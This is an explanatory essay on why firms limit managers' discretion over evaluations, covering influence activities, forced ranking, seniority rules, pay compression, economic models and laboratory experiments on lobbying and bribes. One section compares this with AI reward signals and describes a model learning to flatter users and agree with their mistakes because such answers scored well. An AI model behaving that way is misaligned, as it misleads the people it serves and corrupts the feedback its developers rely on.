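# Rigid evaluation rules versus managerial discretion: the evidence from firms and what it implies for AI reward signals

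## Why firms limit what their managers may decide

Most organisations ask managers to judge how well their staff work, but many restrict what managers may do with that judgement. Part of the reason, according to economists, is that employees whose pay or career depends on their boss's opinion have a motive to influence the boss as well as do their job.

A Chinese government programme shows why firms might limit their managers' discretion. Each year "3+1 Supports" hires more than 30,000 college graduates on two-year contracts in rural townships, as clerks, primary school teachers and clinic nurses. A new clerk has two bosses, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader. Both give her tasks and comment on her work, but the provincial personnel department has named one of them as her evaluator, and she knows which one from the start. She needs a satisfactory evaluation from that boss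 to move to a permanent civil service post, which most of these graduates badly want. *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 3,785 of the graduates in two provinces, where about 40% get such a post. The paper lists things a graduate might do to improve her chances, such as collecting the evaluator's children from school, making the evaluator coffee and running the evaluator's errands, none of which helps the township.

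### Why judgement invites lobbying

The township could avoid the problem by counting output, which works for some jobs. *Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers* cites studies that measured workers by windshields replaced, trees planted or fruit picked. According to the paper, objective measures usually fall short in jobs with many different tasks and changing conditions, in teamwork, and in work that affects the firm's value both now and years later. The township clerk's work is hard to count because she does paperwork, visits villages and takes on whatever else her bosses assign. Teachers can't be compared by their pupils' scores either, because the township primary schools have no common written exam.

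IZA World of Labor's *Performance measures and worker productivity* notes that even in ordinary jobs, firms can rarely observe one person's output at a reasonable cost. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) points out that the quality of software, films or research papers may become clear only in the distant future, though the worker needs to be paid today.

Somebody therefore has to make a subjective evaluation, an assessment that rests on a person's judgement and that nobody can check against a count or a measurement. Discretion is a manager's freedom to set ratings, pay or promotions by such judgement rather than by a fixed rule. It is useful because the boss who works beside the clerk knows things about her work that officials in the provincial capital cannot know. If the organisation removes that discretion, it loses the use of that knowledge.

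The problem is that an employee can influence her boss's opinion directly. An influence activity is anything an employee does to sway the evaluator's decision in their own favour. *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (VoxDev, 2022), a short account of the Chinese study by the same economists, separates productive influence activity from unproductive. The productive kind is extra work on tasks that the evaluator sees or cares about, while the unproductive kind is flattery and personal favours.

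Extra work on an evaluator's pet project is harder to judge than flattery, because the township gets something out of it. But the township loses whatever the employee would otherwise have done for her other boss, which could be worth more or less than what it gained. According to the published version of the Chinese study, *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, part of the influence consisted of employees shifting effort towards tasks that were more important and more visible to the evaluator. A rule that stopped all influence activity might therefore also stop some useful work.

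In their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call an organisation's losses from influence activity "influence costs". Some of the loss is time, as when candidates for promotion polish their credentials instead of doing their present job. Employees also withhold or slant information, which leads their superiors to make worse decisions. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which has to set military budgets using information from the armed services that want the money.

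Influence costs also include the losses from rules meant to prevent lobbying, because the firm would never have chosen those rules if nobody lobbied. If a firm stops managers from talking to the people who might lobby them, it will make some decisions without information it could have had. If it promotes by a rule that ignores talent, it will put some weaker people in important jobs. Such a rule is worth having only if the firm loses less from it than it would from the lobbying it prevents.

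Milgrom and Roberts assume that firms use a cheaper remedy where they can, which is to tell managers to ignore lobbying and to punish anyone who tries it. But they think this often fails, for two reasons. Managers cannot stop listening, because the employees whom a decision affects are often the people who know most about it. And a promise to ignore certain things is hard to keep. Suppose a firm tells its workers that the most productive of them will get the next promotion. Once the year's work is done, the firm sees that somebody else has better training for the senior job, and promoting that person is now the sensible choice. Workers can foresee this, so they spend the year on their credentials. The firm would have done better to bind itself at the start of the year to promoting the most productive worker.

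This argument holds even when managers are honest and intelligent, because employees have a reason to give slanted evidence to a manager who is open to evidence. Discretion also allows favouritism and bribery, but a firm can reduce those by appointing honest people.

### Four rules and what they take from the manager

Firms tie their hands in several ways, and the rules differ in which part of the decision they remove.

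A forced distribution fixes or caps the share of employees who may receive each rating. Versions of it are often called "forced ranking" or "stack ranking", and Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025) likens it to grading on a curve. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has capped high ratings for federal employees at 40% (Federal News Network, *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees*, 2026). Until August 2026, government regulations prohibited forced distributions for most federal staff; Kupor (2026), OPM's director, announced the change in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate*. A forced distribution stops managers from rating everybody highly, but it doesn't determine who gets the high ratings. Employees can still lobby for them, and perhaps have more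 reason to when they are scarce.

A calibration committee is a group, usually of senior managers, that compares the ratings supervisors propose and may change them. OPM's template for briefing federal employees, *Changes to Performance Management*, sets out a typical sequence. The employee writes a self-assessment. Her supervisor gives her a preliminary rating, without regard to any cap, and then ranks the group from highest to lowest performer. A panel of senior staff reviews the ratings and rankings together and assigns the final rating, which the supervisor passes on to the employee. The supervisor no longer has the final say, but the panel mostly knows the employee through what she and the supervisor have written, so both may now need to persuade it. In this template the panel also has to keep within the caps, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of calibration.

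A seniority rule sets pay, promotion or layoffs by length of service. Milgrom and Roberts wrote in 1990 that large Japanese firms promoted largely this way. Of the four rules, this one leaves managers the least discretion. They no longer choose the person at all, so flattering them cannot change who is chosen.

Under pay compression, pay differs less between employees than their measured performance does, and in the extreme case everyone is paid the same. The same Japanese firms kept pay gaps small among employees of the same age. Managers can still judge employees freely, but their judgements have little effect on pay, so employees have less to lobby for. Milgrom and Roberts argue that the Japanese combination of long service, seniority and narrow pay gaps also lets a firm consult its employees widely about decisions, because those employees have little to gain personally from the outcome.

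Uniform pay can drive employees away, as it did in an American takeover that Milgrom and Roberts describe. Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and intended to run it as a separate company. Houston gave its key people large bonuses tied to production. A Tenneco executive insisted on one standard of pay for everyone, and within a year Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees elsewhere in Tenneco coveted the Houston bonuses, which would make the uniform pay a response to employees' attempts to influence managers. They also allow that Tenneco's executives may simply have thought they could cut pay and get away with it, and this one case doesn't establish which explanation is right.

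### Lobbying, effort and information

Whether a rule is worth having depends on how it affects lobbying, effort and information. The same rule can have a good effect on one of these and a bad effect on another.

De Janvry and colleagues explain why influence activity, commonly called lobbying, is hard to study. People hide it because others think it improper. It can also look like ordinary friendliness, as when someone brings the boss coffee. Even when researchers do observe lobbying, they cannot tell how much work it displaced unless something outside the employees' control has led some of them to lobby more than others.

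Effort means how hard people work and on which tasks. Strict rules could reduce it, because a manager's opinion, despite its faults, also rewards good work. An employee whose promotion depends on her hiring date has no reason to flatter her boss, but she also has little reason to do impressive work. Rules that rank people against each other also create a risk of sabotage, which means lowering a colleague's output or measured performance in order to rank above them. It can be as mild as deliberately not passing on a message. OPM calls it a "myth" that its caps will set coworkers against each other, arguing that agencies will apply the caps to larger groups and not within teams. That should weaken the motive in a group of thousands, where sabotaging one colleague hardly changes anyone's chances, but it would help less in a small agency.

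Two habits of evaluators make ratings less informative about the quality of employees' work. Leniency is rating employees higher than their performance warrants. Centrality is bunching ratings together, anywhere on the scale, so that they distinguish too little between employees. Frederiksen and colleagues studied the personnel records of six large companies, nearly all of which used a five- or six-point scale, and found that typically more than 95% of ratings fell on just three values near the top. Bloomberg Government reports that 96% of senior executives in the US civil service received top ratings in 2023.

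Such figures suggest leniency but don't prove it, because executives who reached senior posts may really have been excellent. Identifying leniency requires knowing true performance, and firms use subjective evaluation because they usually don't know it. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, avoided this problem with an online experiment in which workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. The researchers knew what share each worker had got right, while the supervisors saw only a sample. Supervisors gave higher ratings for the same observed work when the rating set the worker's bonus, and those ratings also tended to be less informative about true performance.

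Leniency does not necessarily make ratings less informative. If every manager adds one point to every rating, and the scale has room for it, the ranking stays the same and anyone who knows about the extra point can subtract it. Information is lost when some managers add more than others and nobody knows which ones, or when so many people reach the top of the scale that the best and the merely good get the same rating. Centrality can also be justified. In the model that Kusterer and Sliwka tested, a supervisor who has seen little of someone's work is right to keep the rating close to the average. Forcing that supervisor to spread the ratings out would create differences that don't reflect any knowledge of the employees' work.

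### The same difficulty in AI training

Something similar happens in AI training. Developers train a chatbot partly on a reward signal, a score for the quality of its output. In the basic method, the model produces several answers to a request, people score or compare them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Training needs more scores than people can quickly provide, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on a sample of human judgements to predict the score a person would give, and use it for most of the scoring. Developers can often check mathematics or computer code automatically, much as a firm counts windshields, but the score for advice or an essay rests on a person's judgement or the reward model's imitation of it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, which includes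 better answers but also flattery and agreement with the user's mistakes, if the people who gave the scores tended to like them. As with influence activity, behaviour drifts towards what the evaluator sees and likes, some of it useful and some of it not. Unlike the clerk with the coffee, who knows what she is after, a model can come to flatter people simply because flattery scored well in training, without wanting anything.

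### Where the evidence comes from

Laboratory experiments can show what a rule causes when the researcher knows the true performance, though usually with small stakes and among strangers. Field experiments can show what a rule causes among real employees whose careers are at stake, but only in organisations that agreed to take part. Personnel records show how ratings, pay and careers move together over many years, but seldom what caused what. Reforms can also reveal causes if the rule changed for some people and not for others, and nothing else important changed at the same time.

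## What economic models predict

The case for taking decisions away from managers rests largely on a few economic models from the late 1980s. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, starts from the fact that employees lose something when they change jobs. If an employee could immediately move to an equally good job, or if her contract compensated her for every decision that went against her, her boss's decisions would hardly matter to her and she would have no reason to lobby. Employment contracts usually don't provide such compensation, so a manager with discretion over these decisions should expect employees to spend working time lobbying.

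Cutting discretion everywhere would be wasteful, so Milgrom concludes that firms should cut it mainly for decisions that matter a great deal to employees and very little to the organisation. For example, a hospital ward may need one of two equally capable nurses to work over Christmas. Both nurses care a lot about the decision, but patients get the same care either way. If a manager decides by judgement, both nurses will lobby for weeks. A fixed rota prevents this with almost no loss to the hospital. Candidates for head of surgery will lobby too, but a bad choice could do so much harm that the hospital should keep discretion and put up with the lobbying. An earlier draft by Milgrom, *Quasirents, Influence and Organization Form*, lists some of the benefits a firm loses when it cuts discretion, including better appraisal and coordination.

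### Why a firm might promote the weaker candidate

Promotions are a harder case, because the employees and the firm usually both care who gets the job. A seniority rule can still be the better choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the better of two candidates would be worth $2,000 more to the firm in the new job. If the manager chooses by judgement, each candidate spends $1,500 worth of working time on lobbying, so the firm loses $3,000 even if the manager always chooses correctly. Under a seniority rule, neither candidate lobbies. If length of service is unrelated to ability, the weaker candidate gets the job half the time, which costs the firm $1,000 on average. The firm is therefore $2,000 better off with the seniority rule. If the better candidate were worth $10,000 more, the rule would cost $5,000 on average, and the firm should let the manager choose. These figures leave out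 the useful effort that a seniority rule also discourages.

Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, credits the argument for seniority to Milgrom's paper and to an essay that Milgrom and Roberts published the same year. According to the essay, a firm can respond to lobbying by limiting who talks to decision makers or takes part in decisions, by changing decision criteria to favour people who do productive work well, or by paying employees directly to put their effort where the firm wants it. Milgrom and Roberts find that an efficient firm always starts by limiting access and changing criteria, and uses financial incentives only as a last resort.

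The same reasoning applies to budgets. In their chapter for Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts describe universities that set salaries, research support and teaching loads centrally, which gives each school a reason to complain that another gets more. Other universities make each school cover its spending from its own income. Schools there still complain, but they have less to gain by it. The drawback is that money no longer moves to a school that could make better use of it.

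Firms may also promote by seniority for reasons unrelated to lobbying. In *Firm Growth and Promotion Opportunities*, Powell, Li and Ke (2018) model a firm that motivates people partly through the prospect of promotion. The firm's best policy shifts promotion opportunities between employees hired at different times and depends on seniority. So a seniority rule doesn't by itself show that the firm was worried about influence activity.

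### How cheap lobbying changes the best pay scheme

A firm that cannot stop employees from lobbying their manager can still make pay depend less on the manager's opinion. A small hypothetical model shows how much the firm should reduce that dependence.

An employee exerts effort *e*, which is useful to the firm, and influence *m*, which is not. Her boss sees only their sum, *e* + *m*, as a signal of her performance. The firm pays her a fixed salary plus *b* times the signal, so *b* measures how strongly her pay depends on what the boss sees. The burden of effort on her is *e*²/2 and the burden of influence is *km*²/2, so each extra unit of either is more tiring than the one before. A high *k* means the boss is hard to sway.

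She chooses *e* and *m* to make *b*(*e* + *m*) − *e*²/2 − *km*²/2 as large as possible. She adds effort until the last unit costs her as much as it earns her, which gives *e* = *b*. The same reasoning gives *m* = *b*/*k*. A unit of effort is worth 1 to the firm and a unit of influence is worth nothing. Pay only moves money from the firm to the employee, so the surplus they share is her effort minus what effort and influence cost her:

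*b* − *b*²/2 − *b*²/(2*k*)

This is largest when *b* = *k*/(*k* + 1).

| How hard the boss is to sway | Best *b* | Effort | Influence | Surplus | Surplus if *b* stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard (*k* very large) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *k* = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *k* = 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.5 |

When the boss is nearly impossible to sway, the firm should pay the employee the full value of what the boss sees (*b* = 1). At *k* = 1, the firm should pay half of that value (*b* = 0.5). If it kept *b* at 1, the employee would produce work worth 1, but the work and the lobbying would each cost her 0.5, leaving no surplus for her and the firm to share.

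At *k* = 0.25 she lobbies four times as much as she works, but the firm should still set *b* above zero. Lowering *b* reduces her work and lobbying in the same proportion. Her first units of effort are almost no burden to her and are worth 1 each to the firm, so a weak incentive is always better than none. When lobbying is easy, the firm should therefore weaken pay incentives without abolishing them.

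In this model, nobody works when *b* is zero, as it is under equal pay. Real employees probably would, since they also work out of pride, habit or loyalty. A laboratory experiment has tested how people behave under equal pay.

The model also shows why a firm might limit employees' access to their evaluators before adjusting pay. If doing so raised *k* from 0.25 to 1, the maximum surplus would rise from 0.1 to 0.25, which the firm could not achieve by adjusting *b* alone.

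The best *b* is higher if influence is partly useful, as it was for the Chinese graduates who put extra work into tasks their evaluator could see. If a unit of influence is worth half as much as a unit of effort, the best *b* at *k* = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

### Lobbying a boss who knows about it

An experienced boss expects some exaggeration and allows for it, but in the model of Powell (2012), *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, employees lobby anyway. In Powell's example, two managers disagree about a marketing campaign. The manager who makes the parts wants it to stress durability, and the manager who sells the finished product wants it to stress novelty. Neither knows what customers prefer. Both see evidence, such as focus group results, that is the sum of the truth, noise and any slant either manager has added, perhaps by rewording the questions.

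The manager who makes the decision can work out how much the other will slant the evidence, and subtracts that amount. The other manager still has to slant it, because if she presented honest evidence, her colleague would subtract a slant that wasn't there and she would end up worse off. The slanting doesn't change the decision, so it wastes her time.

In Powell's model, the amount each manager slants the evidence equals the number of decisions she does not control, multiplied by how much she cares about them, how far the two managers disagree, and the weight the decision maker gives to the evidence. Under a closed-door policy, the decision maker sees no new evidence and so gives it no weight. Nobody then has any reason to slant it, but he has to decide on what he already knew. The policy is therefore most attractive when the managers disagree strongly and already know a good deal about the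 question.

The number of decisions someone doesn't control can also matter in practice. In 1984 IBM took authority away from its personal computer division. According to Powell, the division's head then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, handling internal politics and getting approvals, while others ran much of the business in Florida.

Powell's model also implies that rigid practices can be associated with poor performance without causing it. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) scored manufacturers on eighteen management practices and found that firms with higher scores had higher sales and profits and were less likely to go out of business. Rigid practices tend to score badly, but in Powell's model the firms that gain most from them are those with a lot of internal disagreement, which do worse whatever practices they choose. Forcing these firms to adopt less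 rigid practices would leave them worse off still. As Powell acknowledges, this assumes that firms chose their practices well. Outside help could improve matters where managers adopted a bad practice by mistake or had never heard of a better one.

The boss in this model can correct for lobbying because he can predict how much of it there will be. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik drop that assumption in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022). People differ in how well they can game a measure, so a high score may reflect merit or skill at gaming. The more a decision depends on the score, the more people game it and the less the score reveals about merit. Frankel and Kartik conclude that the decision maker should commit in advance to giving the score less weight than would seem right once it is known. This resembles the lesson about *b*, but the aim here is a more accurate decision,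 whereas lowering *b* saves effort that would have gone into lobbying.

### Sabotage and favouritism

Edward Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) gives a different reason for pay compression. When employees compete for a prize, making it bigger encourages them to work harder but also gives them more to gain from sabotaging each other. Narrower pay gaps weaken both motives, so they are most useful where colleagues can easily help or hurt each other's results, as in a small team. By this argument, a forced distribution of ratings could increase sabotage there, because colleagues would compete for a limited number of high ratings.

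Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel's *Favoritism in Organizations* (1996) models supervisors who favour the staff they like, which leads to arbitrary rewards and people in the wrong jobs. Rules that limit supervisors' authority reduce these problems. But supervisors enjoy having authority, so a firm that takes it away loses something it could have offered them in place of pay. Since this favouritism comes from supervisors' own preferences, a rule can be worth having even in a firm where employees don't lobby or flatter their supervisors.

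### When lobbying is informative

In most of these models, influence activity is a waste of time. But Laux (2005), in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, argues that a firm may benefit from demanding it.

In Laux's model, a division manager wants money from headquarters for a project. He enjoys running a larger division, so he would like any project to go ahead, but he benefits more from a profitable one. Headquarters funds the project only if he goes through a laborious process of meetings, presentations and financial analyses. The process produces nothing useful in itself, but a manager who knows that his project is poor won't think it worth the trouble, so his willingness to go through it is evidence that the project is good. The process also gives him a reason to find out how good the project is before he begins the meetings and analyses.

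Headquarters has to decide how laborious to make the process. The manager won't check projects if the process is too easy, because he will fight for all of them, or if it is too hard, because he will give up. He has the strongest reason to check when the trouble of fighting equals the benefit he expects from an average project. That level of difficulty usually doesn't let through exactly the profitable projects, so headquarters has to accept some wrong decisions to get a better-informed manager.

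Laux gets a similar result when the manager cares only about pay. Suppose half of all projects are good and checking one costs the manager 10. Without a lobbying requirement, headquarters has to pay him 40 when he brings a good project and 20 when he admits he has none, an average of 30. Otherwise he would propose every project without checking it. If he has to lobby for projects and lobbying costs him 20, headquarters can stop paying him for admitting he has none, and the average payment falls to 20.

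Laux's argument works only if people with a better case gain more from winning or lose less by lobbying. That seems plausible when a manager lobbies for a project whose later success will reflect on them. It is much less plausible when a clerk makes the boss coffee, since this takes the same effort whether or not she is good at her job. The argument therefore supports requiring a proper business case, but gives little reason to tolerate flattery.

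### Forced ranking in small teams

Forced distributions within teams would misidentify the best and worst employees even if nobody lobbied. McEntire (2025), in *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*, simulated a company of 994 software engineers in 142 teams of seven. The simulation drew each engineer's talent score from a bell curve and assigned engineers to teams at random. Each manager knew exactly how talented everyone on the team was, and had to name the worst engineer for dismissal and the best for promotion. McEntire compared these choices with the true bottom and top 15% of the whole company, about 149 people each. Of the 142 engineers named for dismissal, 45 (32%) were not in the company's bottom 15%, while 52 engineers who were in the bottom 15% were not named. The promotions had the same error rate.

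The managers judged their own teams correctly, but a team of seven is too small to be reliably representative of the company. On average it contains about one person from the company's bottom 15%, but the number varies by chance. The probability that a team has none is 0.85^7, or 32%, and this accounts for all of the simulated error, because the managers of those teams must still name somebody. Another 28% of teams have two or more, and their managers can name only one.

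Larger groups reduce the error. By the same arithmetic, naming the worst two of fourteen would be wrong 23% of the time, and naming the worst ten of seventy would be wrong about 10% of the time. But someone would then have to compare engineers from different teams, which is the purpose of a calibration committee. McEntire expects such committees to reward the most persuasive managers. The simulation cannot confirm this because it does not model lobbying by managers.

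McEntire also ran a version in which talented engineers cluster in some teams, as they might under managers who are good at hiring. The error rate rose to 53%, but that figure depends heavily on the amount of clustering. McEntire assumed that about half of the variation in talent is between teams and did not measure this in a real company. With much weaker clustering, the error rate was 33%, hardly more than with random teams.

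The claim in McEntire's subtitle that forced ranking systems "produce random outcomes" is too strong. Naming engineers for dismissal at random would be right about 15% of the time, while forced ranking would be right 68% of the time with random teams and 46% with clustered ones. Many of the errors are also near misses. With random teams, about three-quarters of the engineers wrongly named would fall between the 15th and 30th percentiles of the company, and only about one team in the company would have to name someone from the top half. Clustering makes the errors more serious, because a strong team may have to name someone who is good by any standard.

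McEntire points out that the simulation favours forced ranking by assuming that managers see talent perfectly, that talent is a single number, and that nobody games the system. Forced ranking could well do worse in real companies. But the simulation doesn't include managers who rate freely, so it cannot show that discretion would do better. Lenient managers might dismiss nobody, in which case the company would keep all 149 of its weakest engineers.

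### Predictions that evidence can test

Taken together, the models give researchers several things to look for:

- Employees should lobby more when one person's opinion decides more of what they care about, and less when they cannot tell whose opinion counts.
- Making pay depend less on a manager's judgement should reduce lobbying and useful effort together. Whether the organisation gains depends on how easy the manager is to sway.
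- Seniority rules should do least harm where candidates differ little in ability, and most where the best candidate is far better than the rest.
- Forced distributions should misclassify more people in small teams and in teams that are unusually strong or weak. Sabotage should be worst where the people competing for a rating can affect each other's results.
- Giving a measure more weight should make it less informative if some people are better at gaming it than others.
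- Firms with rigid rules may perform worse than other firms even where the rules help them. A change in the rules that the firm did not choose is better evidence than a comparison between firms.

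## Laboratory experiments on lobbying, equal pay and forced ratings

In a laboratory, researchers can assign pay rules to groups at random and record every act of lobbying. But they have to decide what counts as lobbying and how much time it wastes, and these choices affect the results.

### A button for looking productive

Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, set up 62 small organisations on computers at an American university, each with a manager and three employees (248 people in all). Their job was to add up tables of 36 small numbers without pen or calculator, in five periods of ten minutes. A correct table earned the organisation 60 cents and a wrong answer cost it 30 cents. Anyone could browse the internet instead of working.

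The manager could also do tables, and could open a screen showing how much each employee had produced. In about half of the organisations, employees also had a "boost" button, which let them add any amount to their figure on the manager's screen. A boost added nothing to real production and froze the employee's own screen for 30 seconds, about half the time an average person needed for a table. The freeze represented the working time that people waste on lobbying.

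The manager always received 40% of what the organisation actually produced. Under discretionary pay, the manager divided the other 60% among the employees at the end of each period. Under equal pay, each employee got 20%. The experiment tested each pay rule with and without the button, using 15 or 16 organisations for each of the four combinations.

Equal pay in this experiment still depended on output. An employee earned 12 cents from each table she solved, whatever the manager's screen showed, so she had some reason to work and no financial reason to boost. A firm that can't measure what each member of a group contributes can copy this only if it can measure what the group produces.

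Under discretionary pay, 55.0% of employees boosted in a given period, and 79.2% did so at least once. The manager learned the organisation's true total at the end of each period, so a large exaggeration would have looked suspicious, and 68.2% of the exaggerations were worth two tables or less. For the same real work, employees who exaggerated by up to two tables received about 3.9 percentage points more of the employees' money (an equal share was 33.3%), or about 38 cents a period at average production. Those who exaggerated by more gained nothing. A single boost cost the organisation about half a table, or 30 cents, and the booster bore only part of that loss.

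Average production per organisation in each period was as follows:

| | No boost button | Boost button |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary pay | $18.62 | $16.25 |
| Equal pay | $16.34 | $17.64 |

Under discretionary pay, the button reduced production by a statistically significant $2.37, or 12.7%. Frozen screens took up only 4.6% of the employees' time, so most of the loss must have had another cause.

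### Did equal pay win?

Once employees could boost, the organisations with equal pay produced $1.39 more than those with discretionary pay. A firm would care about this comparison most, but it included only 16 organisations of each kind, and some groups are better at sums than others. If the pay rule made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 19% of the time (p = 0.194). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%.

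Corgnet and colleagues also tested whether the button changed the gap between the two pay rules (an interaction). Discretionary pay was ahead by $2.28 without the button and behind by $1.39 with it, a swing of $3.67. Chance alone would produce a swing at least that large about 3% of the time (p = 0.032).

The two results are compatible, because we can be fairly confident that lobbying makes discretionary pay worse relative to equal pay without being confident that discretionary pay ends up the worse of the two. The swing probably overstates the cost of lobbying, since about $1.30 of it arose because the equal-pay organisations produced more when they had the button. No theory of lobbying predicts that increase, and it was small enough to be due to chance.

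### Why managers weakened the link between output and pay

The published version of *On the Merit of Equal Pay* (Corgnet, Martin and colleagues, 2019) shows how managers responded to the button. An extra dollar of real output raised an employee's pay by 58 cents when employees could not boost, but by only 39 cents when they could.

The figures on the manager's screen often added up to more than the organisation had produced, so the manager knew that somebody had exaggerated but usually not who. Rewarding the highest figure could mean rewarding the biggest exaggeration, so managers sensibly paid less attention to the figures and spread the money more evenly. This is the same adjustment as lowering *b* in the model of the employee who can sway her boss. But it also reduced what honest employees earned from working harder, and Corgnet and colleagues think this is a large part of why production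 fell.

The evidence for the weakening is less solid than the evidence for the boosting. In the 2015 analysis, the weakening is clear only in cases where managers had looked at the employee's figures. With the other cases included, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.253).

Managers rarely chose equal pay. They paid all three employees the same only slightly more often when boosting was possible (22.5% of cases) than when it wasn't (18.7%). Perhaps they enjoyed making the decision, or thought that employees wanted their pay to reflect their work. Either way, a firm that wants equal pay will probably have to impose it. But equal pay did not clearly increase output, so managers who kept some pay differences were not obviously making a mistake.

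### A formula that anyone could game

The 2019 paper also reports a new experiment without managers. In it, 224 students worked in groups of four for two ten-minute periods. Some groups split their production equally. In others, a formula divided it in proportion to what each member appeared to have produced, including boosts. Each boost froze the member's screen for half a minute and added 40 cents to their apparent production, as much as a correct table, which took about a minute of work.

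Under the formula, 92.9% of people boosted in a given period, and they spent 13.8% of their time looking at a frozen screen. Production was 26.3% lower than under the same formula without the boost button. When boosting was possible, groups with equal pay produced 28.7% more than groups with the formula, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). Without the button, production was about the same under both pay rules.

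There is therefore strong evidence that equal pay works better than a formula people can game, but only weak evidence that it works better than a manager who divides the money by judgement. This is probably because a manager can disregard an implausible figure, while the formula paid for every boost. Employees with a manager also lost much less time to boosting, 4.6% compared with 13.8% under the formula. That comparison is rough, because the two experiments also differed in length, in the value of a table and in how people could use the button.

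The comparison still matters for the choice between rules and discretion, because the formula and equal pay both took the decision away from a manager but had opposite results. A rule protects an organisation from influence activity only if employees cannot manipulate whatever the rule depends on. Participants could inflate their apparent share of the group's production, which the formula used, but not the production itself, which determined equal pay.

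The students had taken a set of tests about six months earlier, so the researchers could see who boosted most under the formula. People who were good at adding boosted less, presumably because they lost more when the screen froze. Spiteful people, meaning those who had tended to make choices that left others worse off, boosted more. So did people with high scores for cognitive reflection, the habit of thinking a question through before answering. These reflective people produced more than others without the button but less with it. Only 56 people worked under the formula with the button, so these results need confirmation. But they fit Frankel and Kartik's assumption that some people are better at gaming a measure than others, and they suggest that the gamers may include people a firm would be keen to hire.

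### Lobbying with nothing to gain

In the experiment with managers, 35.8% of employees boosted in a given period even under equal pay, when boosting could only lose them money. Corgnet and colleagues (2015) suggested that these employees wanted to look good to their manager. Their boosting did not fade over the five periods, which suggests they were not just trying out the button, and most of them still chose small, believable amounts. Corgnet and colleagues also cite an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) in which people on a flat wage gave up money to improve their rank.

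The experiment without managers casts some doubt on this, because 33.3% of people boosted in a given period under equal pay even though there was no manager to impress. About half of them did it only once, and boosting declined from the first period to the second, which looks like curiosity. Curiosity probably explains much of the boosting in both experiments. If the desire to impress a boss explains the rest, pay compression will reduce lobbying in real firms without ending it.

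### Talking to the referee

Pressing a button to inflate a figure is more like padding a report than flattering the boss. Corgnet and colleagues mention an experiment closer to flattery, by Robin and colleagues (2014), in which managers set workers' pay after seeing both their performance and their opinions on matters unrelated to work. Workers were able to raise their pay by expressing opinions similar to the manager's.

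Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2025), in *An experimental investigation of lobbying and bribes*, let people argue their case in their own words. They divided 416 participants into pairs of a worker and a referee. The worker had five minutes to form English words from the letters "aabbells" and deserved a bonus if the words were worth at least 200 points. The referee scored the words and decided whether to award the bonus. Some of the valid words are obscure, which left room for argument. The researchers set the threshold so that few workers would reach it, and 195 workers fell short.

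An undeserved bonus hurt other people by reducing what each winner received. A sole winner in a session received $55, two winners received $25 each, and five received $7 each. Referees also faced a 10% chance of an audit, with a fine if they had decided wrongly.

In some versions of the experiment, the worker and referee could exchange typed messages before and during the scoring. In some, the worker could offer the referee a bribe of up to $5, which the referee could keep only by awarding the bonus. The table gives the share of workers below the threshold who received the bonus anyway:

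| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No bribes | 21.3% | 35.4% |
| Bribes possible | 21.6% | 38.8% |

Gneezy and colleagues found that chat raised the share of undeserved bonuses from 21.4% to 37.1% (p = 0.016) when they combined the versions with and without bribes. In the versions without bribes alone, the increase was nearly as large, but with about half as many people it was not significant (p = 0.127). The conclusion that talk alone sways referees therefore depends on assuming that talk has much the same effect whether or not bribes are possible. The similar increases in the two rows of the table make this plausible.

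Among workers who missed the threshold, those who missed it narrowly were more likely to get the bonus than those who missed it by a lot, and chat did not noticeably change this. The referees' later estimates of the scores also matched the true scores about equally well with and without chat. But 22.7% of referees who had chatted put an undeserving worker's score at 200 or more, compared with 9.2% of those who had not. Chat made referees more lenient, which raised everybody's chances by a similar amount.

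This leniency did not change the workers' ranking, but in the versions with chat, every worker could talk to the referee. In an office where only some employees can lobby the boss, the same leniency would change who wins.

Unlike the chat, bribes hardly changed the number of undeserved bonuses, but they changed who received them. Undeserved bonuses went to 28.4% of workers when bribes were impossible and 30.0% when they were possible. Among workers below the threshold, 40.9% of those who offered a bribe received the bonus, compared with 8.8% of those who could have offered one and didn't. When bribes were possible, coming close to the threshold no longer helped. A firm that checked only how many undeserved bonuses it paid would therefore miss the effect of the bribes, though it would notice the effect of the chat.

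A referee who cared only about money would have accepted every bribe. Even a $1 bribe was worth taking, because a one-in-ten chance of losing the dollar and paying a $2.50 fine cost 35 cents on average. Yet referees turned down more than half of the undeserving workers who offered one. Gneezy and colleagues take this as a sign that many people have moral qualms about misjudging someone's work on purpose. Referees may resist talk less, since a referee who has been persuaded that a doubtful word counts needn't feel dishonest.

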